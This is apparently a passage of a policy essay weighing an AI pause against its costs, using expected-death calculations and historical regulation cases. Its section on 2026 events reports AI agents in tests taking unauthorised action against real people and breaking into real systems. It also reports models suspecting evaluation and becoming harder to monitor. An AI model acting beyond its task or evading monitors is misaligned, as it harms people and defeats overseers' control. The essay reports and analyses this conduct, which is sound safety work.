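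Acemoglu and Lensman consider harmful misuse, after which people can still keep the technology out of other sectors. No one could do that after extinction, so people would have to learn about the risk of extinction from smaller events.

### How much would a year's wait have to teach?

The 2% risk discussed earlier amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Suppose that, if AI is dangerous, waiting a year has a 10% chance of exposing the danger in time for people to avert it. Waiting would then save 16 million expected lives, or 80 million if the chance were 50%. About 62 million people die each year, so if AI would end all deaths, a year's wait would mean about 62 million more of them. Waiting is therefore a mistake at 10% and worthwhile at 50%.

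The break-even chance is *f* × 0.76% / *p*, where *f* is the share of deaths that AI would prevent and *p* is the risk of extinction.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Chance needed if the risk is 0.5% | If the risk is 2% | If the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Impossible | 38% | 15% |
| Half | 76% | 19% | 7.6% |
| A tenth | 15% | 3.8% | 1.5% |

These are demanding figures for anyone who expects AI to end ageing, and easy ones for anyone who expects only better drugs.

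To expose the danger in time, researchers have to find it and convince companies and governments to act. If researchers have a 50% chance of finding the danger, but companies and governments would act on the finding only half the time, the wait saves 40 million expected lives instead of 80 million, too few to make up for 62 million deaths.

Pausing AI development saves nobody if people learn nothing during the pause, whether the risk of catastrophe is 2% or 20%. Critics who argue for a pause because a catastrophe would be irreversible therefore still have to say what people would learn during it that they wouldn't learn otherwise.

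### Do people make technology safe by using it?

Barnett thinks people would learn very little during a pause. He argues that aircraft, cars, lifts, electrical systems and anaesthesia became safe because ordinary people used them on a large scale, not because people stopped developing them to think or because researchers tested them only in laboratories. Problems appeared under real conditions, engineers and doctors found solutions, and the next version included the fixes. In his view, a pause would mostly interrupt this process.

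Barnett believes AI is following the same course. Models have become better at doing what users want and at keeping to their safety guidelines. He sees no evidence that their good behaviour is an act, and says that little beyond "bare logical possibility" supports the idea.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, leaving time to adapt, because companies and institutions adopt new methods slowly. They want governments to aim for resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, instead of trying to keep most people from having powerful AI. For example, a fraudster's request that a model write a polite email to an employee can look like anyone else's, but an email filter can still catch the scam. They also warn that confining AI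 to a few companies creates single points of failure. If one of them loses control of its system, a society that had relied on keeping AI scarce would have few other defences.

Resilience works well against harms that leave society functioning. Better vaccines and hospitals would reduce the deaths from an AI-designed virus, which lowers *L* as well as *p*. Resilience works less well against an AI that can outmanoeuvre the people who maintain the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that scenario very speculative, so their approach is most convincing to someone who already expects slow AI progress.

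Even if Barnett is right about deployment, it doesn't follow that AI development should speed up. The commenter titotal agreed that people adapt to technology as it spreads, but pointed out that rapid change is harder to adapt to. If each new model arrives in half the time, people have half as long to find and fix the faults in the last one. Barnett's history is a better argument against halting AI than for accelerating it, and is compatible with the gradual adoption that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend.

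The failures in his examples are also small enough for people to learn from afterwards, which a catastrophe from AI would not be. A plane crash kills at most a few hundred people, and investigators can examine the wreckage while the other planes stay on the ground. AI systems might also behave better when they are being inspected, which aircraft don't do. Use and repair can prevent an AI catastrophe only if smaller failures come first and people notice them and fix the cause before the systems become much more capable.

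### Did mistakes come to light in time in 2026?

Events in 2026 provide a partial test, and several favour Barnett. In August the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But both the pause and the restart were unusually easy because the institute controlled the tests and wanted to resume them.

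Another mistake took much longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the cases in July, but it missed the fourth, which dated from January. It found that case in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

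The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR had reviewed Anthropic's argument that this model posed little risk of sabotage, and drew some confidence from its weeks of public use without major incidents (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). That observation was correct, since the January break-in happened in a test. But neither METR nor Anthropic knew that one of the incidents that would have been most relevant to the review had already happened.

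An optimist can fairly reply that Anthropic did find the mistake, partly because of outside scrutiny, and that nobody died. But finding it took seven months, and by August the company was already assessing the risks of a later model, Mythos 5. A blog post on that assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights that Anthropic also took eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers that guard against misuse of its models for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

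Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from the company's models separately, and concludes that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from either. Part of its case is that earlier models showed little sign of severe hidden misalignment. Learning from deployment in this way provides reasonable evidence as long as new models resemble old ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

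Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this part of the assessment for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is mixed evidence for Barnett's argument. Aircraft became safer even as they became faster and larger, but if current AI is safe mainly because it is weak, its record is little evidence that stronger AI will be safe.

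In November METR examined the danger that AI will automate AI research, this time with much more access. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. An early warning threshold is less useful if experts can't agree months later whether a model has crossed it.

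Developers often use one AI to monitor another by having it read the other's actions and written reasoning. How well the monitor can catch misbehaviour depends partly on the AI it is watching, a property researchers call that AI's monitorability. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the conditions that make monitoring possible as UK AISI tested new models. They found in December that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

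Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence for Barnett's view that current models are sincere. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one set of alignment tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't refute Barnett's view, because a model can suspect a test without faking good behaviour.

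In May, Jordan Taylor, the lead author of the December study, gave a personal view that oversight was "pretty decent" because people could usually catch an AI that deliberately misbehaved. But Taylor suspected that oversight would become harder, mainly because more capable models would be better at evading it.

If monitoring keeps getting harder, a year of deployment will reveal fewer of the dangers that matter most. That weakens the optimists' reply but doesn't prove that a pause would be better. During a pause, researchers would learn about monitoring only if someone funded their work and gave them access to the best models. They could also do much of that work without a pause, though they would have less time before the next generation of models arrived.

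### Are restrictions any easier to undo?

Optimists also deny that restrictions are temporary. In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose open-ended legal limits that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He thought governments could do this by banning AI openly, extending a pause they had meant to be short, or setting safety standards so strict that nobody could meet them.

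He expected a temporary pause to continue by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is safe. If the main fear is that an AI will hide its intentions, six months of testing won't remove that fear, and perhaps decades won't either. The hardware overhang from a long pause would make governments even more reluctant to end it.

A small chance that a pause gets stuck greatly increases the deaths expected from it. Suppose a government plans a one-year pause, but there is a 20% chance that it lasts ten years. The expected length is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 years. If AI would end all deaths, about 174 million people would die in that time, while a 2% risk of catastrophe amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Even a pause that was certain to expose the danger would then lose more lives than it saved. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the pause would need about an 11% chance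 of exposing the danger to break even, compared with about 4% if it were sure to end on time.

Past moratoriums don't provide a reliable figure to replace the 20%. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research within a few years, and the US government ended its 2014 pause on funding for some dangerous virus research in 2017. But Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 turned into a permanent phase-out, and many countries still ban human cloning. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed in 1961, but a treaty banned most types of test two years later. These are only a handful of well-known cases, and a ban that lasts isn't necessarily a mistake, since most people may still want it, as may be true of cloning.

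How long a rule lasts depends partly on who made it. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a mistake in a statute can take years to correct. An executive rule is easier to drop. Winter and Bullock recount that the Biden administration proposed to make developers of the most advanced AI report their safety tests to the government, and that the government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Thierer cites Deloitte's count of federal regulations that had never been updated, but the count doesn't separate rules officials couldn't change from rules nobody wanted to change.

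Laws that prevent regulation can be just as hard to undo. In 2025 Congress considered barring US states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Winter and Bullock argue that such a ban would probably have survived even if it proved unwise, and that Congress would probably not have replaced the state laws with anything substantial. A society that adopts AI everywhere may also find it hard to stop using it, which is the kind of irreversibility Acemoglu and Lensman model.

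The critics are therefore right that a bad rule can be repealed, since even a pause that went badly wrong would leave people alive to end it. But repeal may take decades, and millions of people could die in the meantime. Legislators could reduce that danger by making a pause expire automatically unless they vote to renew it, though Barnett would expect them to keep renewing it because AI had not been proven safe. His objection is stronger against a pause that lasts until there is such proof than against one where the law sets an end date and names the tests developers have to pass.

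### Which measures would people regret least?

If both AI and its regulation can be hard to reverse, one response is to look for measures that would be useful however AI turns out. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, takes this approach. He opposes early regulation even though he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that superintelligence has an 80–90% chance of arriving within 20 years.

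Ball worries that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules limit what people can do later. His example is open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. It might stop a few companies from becoming overwhelmingly powerful, or it might turn out to be a terrible idea, and he says he doesn't know which. A strict law passed now could eliminate it before anyone found out. This is also an option-value argument, but the choice Ball wants to keep open is whether and how to regulate.

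He changes his mind as evidence comes in. He opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. A year later, impressed by new models that could reason through problems step by step, he supported its milder successor, SB 53.

One measure Ball favours now is screening by the companies that make synthetic DNA, which would check who their customers are and whether an order resembles a dangerous virus. He concedes that someone could get round a check on sequences longer than 50 units by ordering shorter pieces and joining them. He would therefore add intelligence work and monitoring for outbreaks, each of which also catches only some of the attempts.

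If two independent layers like these each stop 95% of attempts, only 1 attempt in 400 gets through both. That would be excellent for most crimes, but for a virus that could kill most of humanity, it is enough only if very few people try. Ball accepts some remaining risk because he thinks stopping everyone would require massive government intrusion into private life.

Winter and Bullock base a policy programme on a similar idea. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now, while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate it well later. Governments would test models themselves, hire far more experts, protect employees who reveal dangers, help companies guard against theft and require them to report on their most advanced models. Building this capacity takes years, so a government that waited for unmistakable danger would probably start too late.

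Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model after a final training run that apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock think an agency could have revised the threshold much faster than the legislature.

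Measures this light need to achieve very little to be worthwhile. Under the abandoned US reporting rule, by their estimate, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months. Suppose such a rule delayed AI by a whole day. Even if AI would end all deaths, so that about 170,000 people died because of the delay, the rule would save as many lives on average if it had just over a 0.1% chance of exposing a 2% danger in time.

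A libertarian might object that officials with the power to regulate will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock take this objection seriously. They rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and they leave out broader emergency powers because governments could abuse them.

Critics who put the risk at 10% or more will find the programme too weak, because gathering information doesn't make an AI safer until someone acts on it. Winter and Bullock would bring in stronger rules once it becomes clear that public safety requires them. The UK findings suggest this may not become clear, since the evidence would have to come from systems that are getting harder to monitor.

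The conditional rules that Winter and Bullock themselves suggest, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, are a partial solution. A government could make the loss of oversight the condition. Testers would regularly plant misbehaviour in advanced models and record how often monitors caught it. If the rate fell below an agreed level, developers would have to stop training more capable models until it recovered. The rule would impose little burden while monitoring worked, but it would fail if monitors caught the planted misbehaviour and missed real misbehaviour.

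## Do past regulations show that overcaution is the usual error?

Barnett doubts that governments would stop at light measures. In a summary of his views on AI risk, he wrote that societies usually regulate technologies too heavily, and that he struggled to name any that are clearly underregulated today. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to be different. If he is right, governments will overregulate AI without any encouragement, and people who campaign for more rules will add to the excess.

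This argument relies on a base rate, the share of past cases in which something happened. Estimating one requires a list of cases and a way to score them, and Barnett gave neither. One person replied to him that synthetic biology and experiments that make viruses more dangerous are underregulated, so people disagree even about present-day technologies. Other optimists rely on particular examples, and economists have tried to measure the losses caused by caution in several of them.

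### Nuclear power

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany closed almost half of its nuclear power stations and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used machine learning on hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal-fired stations and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They put the phase-out's cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from fossil fuels killed more people.

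In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues had estimated a higher cost of $12 billion a year, or about €11 billion. Over 70% of that comes from an estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year, which works out to more than $7.6 million per death. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the estimate of deaths.

Even the lower figures make the closures hard to defend as protection against accidents. If a severe accident cost a hypothetical €400 billion, the closures would have to prevent one every 50 to 130 years to be worthwhile. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures were justified.

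But the extra deaths came from pollution that Germany allowed coal-fired power stations to emit, and those stations ran more because reactors closed. The study is therefore evidence that Germany overregulated nuclear power and also that it underregulated coal, a technology Barnett could have named.

Japan's reactors also stopped after the accident, and electricity prices rose as fossil fuels replaced them. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that people used less energy in response, and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices killed more people than the accident did. In a 2020 brief, Neidell and colleagues gave the accident's toll as about 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Deaths from higher prices would probably exceed that total within four years, but only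 if the estimates, which covered part of the country, hold for all of it.

The closures should be judged by the later accidents they prevented, since they couldn't save anyone from one that had already happened. That makes them look worse, because they would have had to prevent another Fukushima about every four years to be justified on deaths alone. On the other hand, nine-tenths of the accident's deaths came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution, and a count of deaths leaves out the homes and land that people lost. When Neidell and colleagues published the study in 2021, they left the comparison with the accident out of the abstract and kept the finding about cold weather.

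Closures also don't explain why so few companies build new reactors. Thierer thinks precaution has all but destroyed the nuclear industry, and new reactors did become extremely expensive in the United States. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun, Kavlak et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than to reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. These causes are hard to separate, since a rule that changes during construction also means more supervision. Regulation is part of the explanation, but Thierer's account leaves out a lot of bad project management.

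### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified crop that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds children and makes them more likely to die of infections. Researchers produced a prototype in 1999, but India has never approved the rice. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, assumed that farmers there could have planted it from 2002. Using pessimistic assumptions about how much it would help, they calculated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the following decade. (They gave later years less weight. Without that discount, the figure is 2 million.)

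They also asked how much harm the government must have expected from the rice for the delay to make sense. Their model builds on Arrow and Fisher's work on option value, and has five quantities:

- *N* is the net benefit of the rice, apart from the feared harm.
- *G* is the feared harm, which the government treats as irreversible.
- *q* is the probability that the fear turns out to be unfounded.
- *h* is the yearly rate at which the answer might arrive, so that the average wait is 1/*h* years.
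- *μ* is the discount rate.

The government should approve the rice immediately if

*G* < *N* × (*μ* + (1 − *q*) × *h*) / (*μ* + *h*).

With an average wait of ten years, a 50% chance that the fear is unfounded and a discount rate of about 3%, the fraction is 0.61. *N* was about $2.76 billion, so the government must have acted as if it feared a loss of at least $1.7 billion, 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this feared loss as a measure of the opponents' power.

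However, they inferred the $1.7 billion from the delay itself. If the rice was late for some other reason, the figure doesn't measure what opponents achieved. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeding problems had caused the delay, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. Breeders in the Philippines, where the leading research took place, still couldn't get the rice to yield as well as the varieties farmers already grew, and they hadn't even applied for approval. Activists had destroyed a test plot in 2013, but it was one small plot among many. Stone added that the Philippines had meanwhile greatly reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means.

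Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that the 2002 date came from experienced breeders, and that regulation had caused some of the breeding problems. Regulators assess each insertion of new genes separately. Testing many insertions at once would have been very expensive, so developers chose one and crossed it into local varieties. They also pointed out that vitamin A deficiency remained common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Their reply is a good reason to think the rules slowed the work, but it doesn't establish that the rice would have been ready in 2002 without them.

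The most recent estimate of the damage has a similar problem. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) reports a calculation by Abi Olvera, research director at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, that the delay killed about 106,000 children and blinded at least 210,000. That is about 5,300 deaths a year over twenty years. The Global Burden of Disease study estimated that vitamin A deficiency killed about 17,000 people worldwide in 2021, so the rice would have had to prevent nearly a third of these deaths. Olvera's figure is less extreme than this comparison suggests, because the deficiency killed more children in earlier years, but one critic still guessed that the figure was three to ten times too high.

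Events since 2021 are better evidence of overregulation. The Philippine government approved commercial planting in July 2021, and the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice (2024), the state institute that developed the rice there. Bautista reported that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects of the rice and a modified eggplant. The Supreme Court was still reviewing that decision in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin (2025).

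The Rio Declaration uses the same phrase only to stop governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. The Philippine court treated uncertainty as a reason to block a crop that regulators had already approved, even though nobody can be fully certain about any new food.

### Drug approval

People have argued about overcaution in American drug regulation for more than fifty years. Before 1962, a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. A law passed that year also required proof from controlled trials that the drug worked, and gave the agency control over how companies tested drugs on people. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the law's cost.

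Seidman's *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?* explains Peltzman's method. If companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs before the 1962 law, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. Peltzman compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. He concluded that the law had saved patients only about $100 million a year in wasted spending. He estimated that they lost $300 million to $400 million a year because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because of weaker competition. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, he compared the net loss to a 5% to 10% tax on all prescriptions.

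The FDA objected at a 1973 Senate hearing that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that the supply of important ones had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman had already allowed for the earlier decline, and he later replied that the FDA's definition of "important" was highly subjective. More fundamentally, Peltzman judged drugs by what doctors chose to prescribe, while the senators thought doctors often chose badly and preferred to rely on experts.

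The senators pressed Peltzman to name a valuable drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. He reluctantly mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. In 1975 practolol's manufacturer withdrew it from general use because it had seriously damaged some patients' eyes and the linings of their abdomens. The example shows how easily an outsider can mistake a justified delay for a needless one, though it doesn't refute Peltzman's estimate, which didn't depend on particular drugs.

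The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971 more carefully, and concluded that Britain had gained more from getting drugs earlier than it had lost from side effects. This persuaded the FDA, which Peltzman had failed to do, and in 1974 the head of its drugs bureau withdrew the agency's earlier claim that Americans weren't missing any valuable drugs. FDA staff told Seidman that one sceptical official had helped prevent the approval of any new cardiovascular drug between 1968 and 1972.

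In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees in return for faster reviews. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, used this change to test whether the agency had been too slow. Approval times had been falling by about 2% a year, and after the change they fell by 9% to 10% a year. Philipson and Sun valued the earlier access at $18 billion to $31 billion. To estimate the harm, they counted every death reported in connection with drugs that were approved under the new system and later withdrawn. These deaths amounted to 55,600 lost years of life, which they valued at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

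This is the most convincing evidence of overcaution in medicine, because Philipson and Sun overstated most of the harm. They assumed that each drug caused every death reported for it, and that a slower FDA would have rejected all the drugs it later withdrew. But they left out nonfatal illnesses, and the lowest estimate of the benefit is only slightly above the highest estimate of the harm.

An agency can also be too strict with some drugs and too lax with others. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which standard of proof would do the least harm for each disease. The usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. In an earlier draft, the best figure for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, because patients with no other treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the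 best figure was below 2.5%.

Regulators might favour delay because approving something harmful draws more criticism than failing to approve something useful. An FDA commissioner complained in the 1970s that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise approvals, but that he couldn't find one about a failure to approve a drug. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) uses the term "invisible graveyard" for patients who die waiting for a good drug and who, unlike those injured by a bad one, can't testify.

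*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) adds that people waiting for an approved treatment often use untested substitutes, so delay exposes them to the danger the rules are meant to prevent. It also finds that the fast approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits to health and the economy.

### Apps after the EU's data protection law

Of these precedents, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest to AI. It limits how companies may collect and use personal data, and the European Union began enforcing it in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. It found that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear, and that the number of new ones fell by half. In the paper's model of the market, the law eventually reduces the benefit users get from apps by about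 a third.

Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the long-run loss comes mainly from apps that would have succeeded but that nobody built. The model has to estimate how good those would have been. Janssen and colleagues also didn't put a value on privacy, which was the purpose of the law. Their study shows that a broad digital rule can cause large economic losses, but someone who cares enough about privacy could accept all their figures and still support the law.

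### When caution came too late

Critics of the optimists cite cases of too little caution. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) lists asbestos, the pesticide DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs (gases once used in fridges and spray cans). Their inventors all meant to help people. Sceptics had little influence because the benefits seemed large and the harms were easy to dispute, and millions of people suffered.

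| Product | Early warning | Later restriction | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | A British factory inspector reports its dangers in 1898 | Britain bans the last type in 1999 | 101 |
| Leaded petrol | Scientists object at a US government conference in 1925 | The United States bans it for road vehicles in 1996 | 71 |
| CFCs | Chemists predict damage to the ozone layer in 1974 | Governments agree a treaty to limit them in 1987 | 13 |

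Governments imposed partial limits on all three before these dates, and an early warning isn't proof. Still, the harm was enormous. The World Health Organization estimates that workplace asbestos kills more than 200,000 people a year, almost twice the total deaths Olvera attributes to two decades without Golden Rice. An optimist can fairly reply that most of these mistakes began before modern safety agencies existed, and that the agencies may since have become too cautious.

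Sometimes caution worked. In the early 1960s the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because its maker hadn't tested it properly. In countries that had allowed it, thousands of babies were born with severe deformities. In the United States, Seidman counts ten such births to women who had taken American supplies of the drug in early pregnancy. Even those ten happened because the law let companies distribute experimental drugs almost without supervision, and the maker had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors.

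Optimists and critics can both use the thalidomide case. Kelsey blocked the drug under the old law, so the case doesn't justify the proof-of-effectiveness requirement that Congress added in 1962 and Peltzman criticised, though it does justify the new controls on experimental drugs. Peltzman thought Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of such tragedies in return for faster medical progress. This position is reasonable for drugs, because a country can survive a tragedy like thalidomide and withdraw the drug.

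### How did people choose these cases?

Nobody has scored how well governments regulated a random sample of technologies. Instead, each side picks its own examples, such as Golden Rice for optimists and asbestos for critics. More's list of chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays includes only technologies he already knew had turned out well.

Barnett's own test is biased in a subtler way, because he asks which technologies are underregulated now. That excludes leaded petrol and asbestos in most rich countries, where governments have already corrected those mistakes. Someone asking in 1960 could have named both, along with cigarettes and DDT. Governments have also corrected some overcaution, as the faster drug reviews show, so the present-day list leaves out corrected errors of both kinds.

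The evidence is also uneven. Economists can compare how much coal Germany burned before and after it closed its reactors, but they have nothing to compare when a rule prevents a disaster everywhere. People know that Kelsey was right to keep thalidomide off the market only because other countries sold it. If every regulator had refused it, people might now cite it as a harmless sedative that regulators wrongly kept from patients. The people saved by a successful rule are hard to identify, as are the victims of delay.

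Even a fair count of regulatory errors would leave out how much harm each one did. Suppose governments overregulate nine technologies out of ten and underregulate the tenth. If overregulation kills 10,000 people in each of the nine cases and underregulation kills 10 million in the tenth, strict rules for all ten would have been the better policy. Restrictions on AI can likewise be worth having even if they are probably unnecessary.

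### Can mistakes that people survived say anything about one they might not?

The harm in all these cases was limited, as it was with the aircraft and lifts that Barnett cites, so people could notice it and change the rules. Nielsen describes even CFCs and DDT as serious but not a threat to civilisation.

Visible damage also helps explain the overcaution. More than 100 Americans died in 1937 from a medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and Congress passed its first law on drug approval the next year. Thalidomide led to the 1962 law, and Fukushima led to the reactor closures. Golden Rice and the GDPR don't fit this pattern, but the other cases suggest that governments overreact to disasters they have seen, which is different from overreacting to every new technology.

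AI hasn't yet caused a disaster on that scale, and the American response has been weaker than Barnett's base rate would suggest. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the federal government abandoned its proposed reporting rule. A serious accident may still lead to the overreaction Barnett predicts, unless the first one kills everyone.

However dangerous past technologies had been, history couldn't contain an example of one that caused human extinction, because nobody would be here to record it. That makes a clean record less reassuring than it looks. Even without this problem, surviving a few dozen technologies would be weak evidence that they were safe. If 30 technologies had each carried an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all of them would be 0.98^30, or about 55%. It would take about 150 such technologies to bring that chance below 5%.

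Nielsen illustrates the problem with two calculations about nuclear weapons. In 1946 physicists concluded that a thermonuclear explosion could not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, which would have ended almost all life. In 1954 the designers of an American bomb called Castle Bravo expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. Scientists could study the lithium error afterwards and correct it, which they could not have done if they had been wrong about nitrogen.

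The record is much more useful for estimating *C*, the harm from restricting AI that would have been safe, than for estimating *p*, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. It shows that restrictions can cause many deaths that their supporters don't see, and that the outcome depends on what people use instead. Germans replaced nuclear power with coal, and patients who had no approved treatment tried unapproved ones. A government that restricts medical AI should therefore ask whether patients would see a doctor instead or go without advice. The record also gives some reason to expect a low *r*, the share of the danger that a restriction removes, when officials target the wrong product.

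### Was every feared technology once called exceptional?

Optimists can fairly reply that opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops also called trial and error too dangerous, because radiation or altered genes might spread irreversibly. If describing a danger as irreversible is enough to dismiss the record of past regulation, critics of any technology can dismiss it.

Wesseler and Zilberman's formula suggests why campaigners might exaggerate in this way. In the Golden Rice calculation, a dollar of feared irreversible harm counts as much as $1.63 of ordinary costs. If the government expects an answer in one year instead of ten, the same dollar counts as $1.94. Opponents therefore have an incentive to raise new fears shortly before a decision. People who want to stop AI have the same incentive, whether or not the danger is real.

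This is a good reason to ask for evidence that a harm would be irreversible and to be sceptical of people who have given false warnings before. It should lower an optimist's estimate of *p*, but not to zero. Someone who thinks 49 out of 50 extinction warnings are false alarms still gives the next one a 2% chance of being right.

The past warnings were also mostly about smaller dangers. Greenpeace claimed that Golden Rice could worsen malnutrition, and nobody thought a sedative or a phone app could end civilisation. Few technologies have made large numbers of experts fear for humanity's survival, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. No country has used them in war for 81 years, but Nielsen notes that on at least two occasions a single person prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange. Governments tightly control bomb materials, and even people who think reactors are overregulated rarely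 want to relax that control. Optimists who compare AI to a reactor and critics who compare it to a bomb both need evidence about what AI can do, which the history of other technologies doesn't provide.

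## Does caution by one country or company buy any safety?

Most of the calculations so far imagine a planner who decides for the whole world. Real companies and governments each control only their own AI, and many people who oppose restrictions conclude that caution by any one of them would achieve nothing. The inevitability argument runs as follows:

1. Someone will soon build superintelligence, whatever any one company or country decides.
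2. If a careful developer stops, a less careful one will get there first.
3. Stopping alone therefore changes who is first, not whether AI arrives, and makes a catastrophe more likely.

If this is right, *r*, the share of the danger that a restriction removes, is zero or even negative for anyone who acts alone.

American leaders made versions of this argument in September 2026. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). On the same day, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips in question, wants the United States to move "as fast as we can", but without releasing unsafe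 products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

People who fear AI also make this argument. Amodei (2026) calls for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

These speakers differ on what would make a winner worse. Johnson was worried about national security, and Amodei about authoritarian power. A Chinese victory could be terrible for other countries even if people kept full control of the AI, but that is a different danger from catastrophic AI risk. Trump's slogan also assumes that whoever builds the AI will control it, and if nobody can, it makes little difference which country builds it first.

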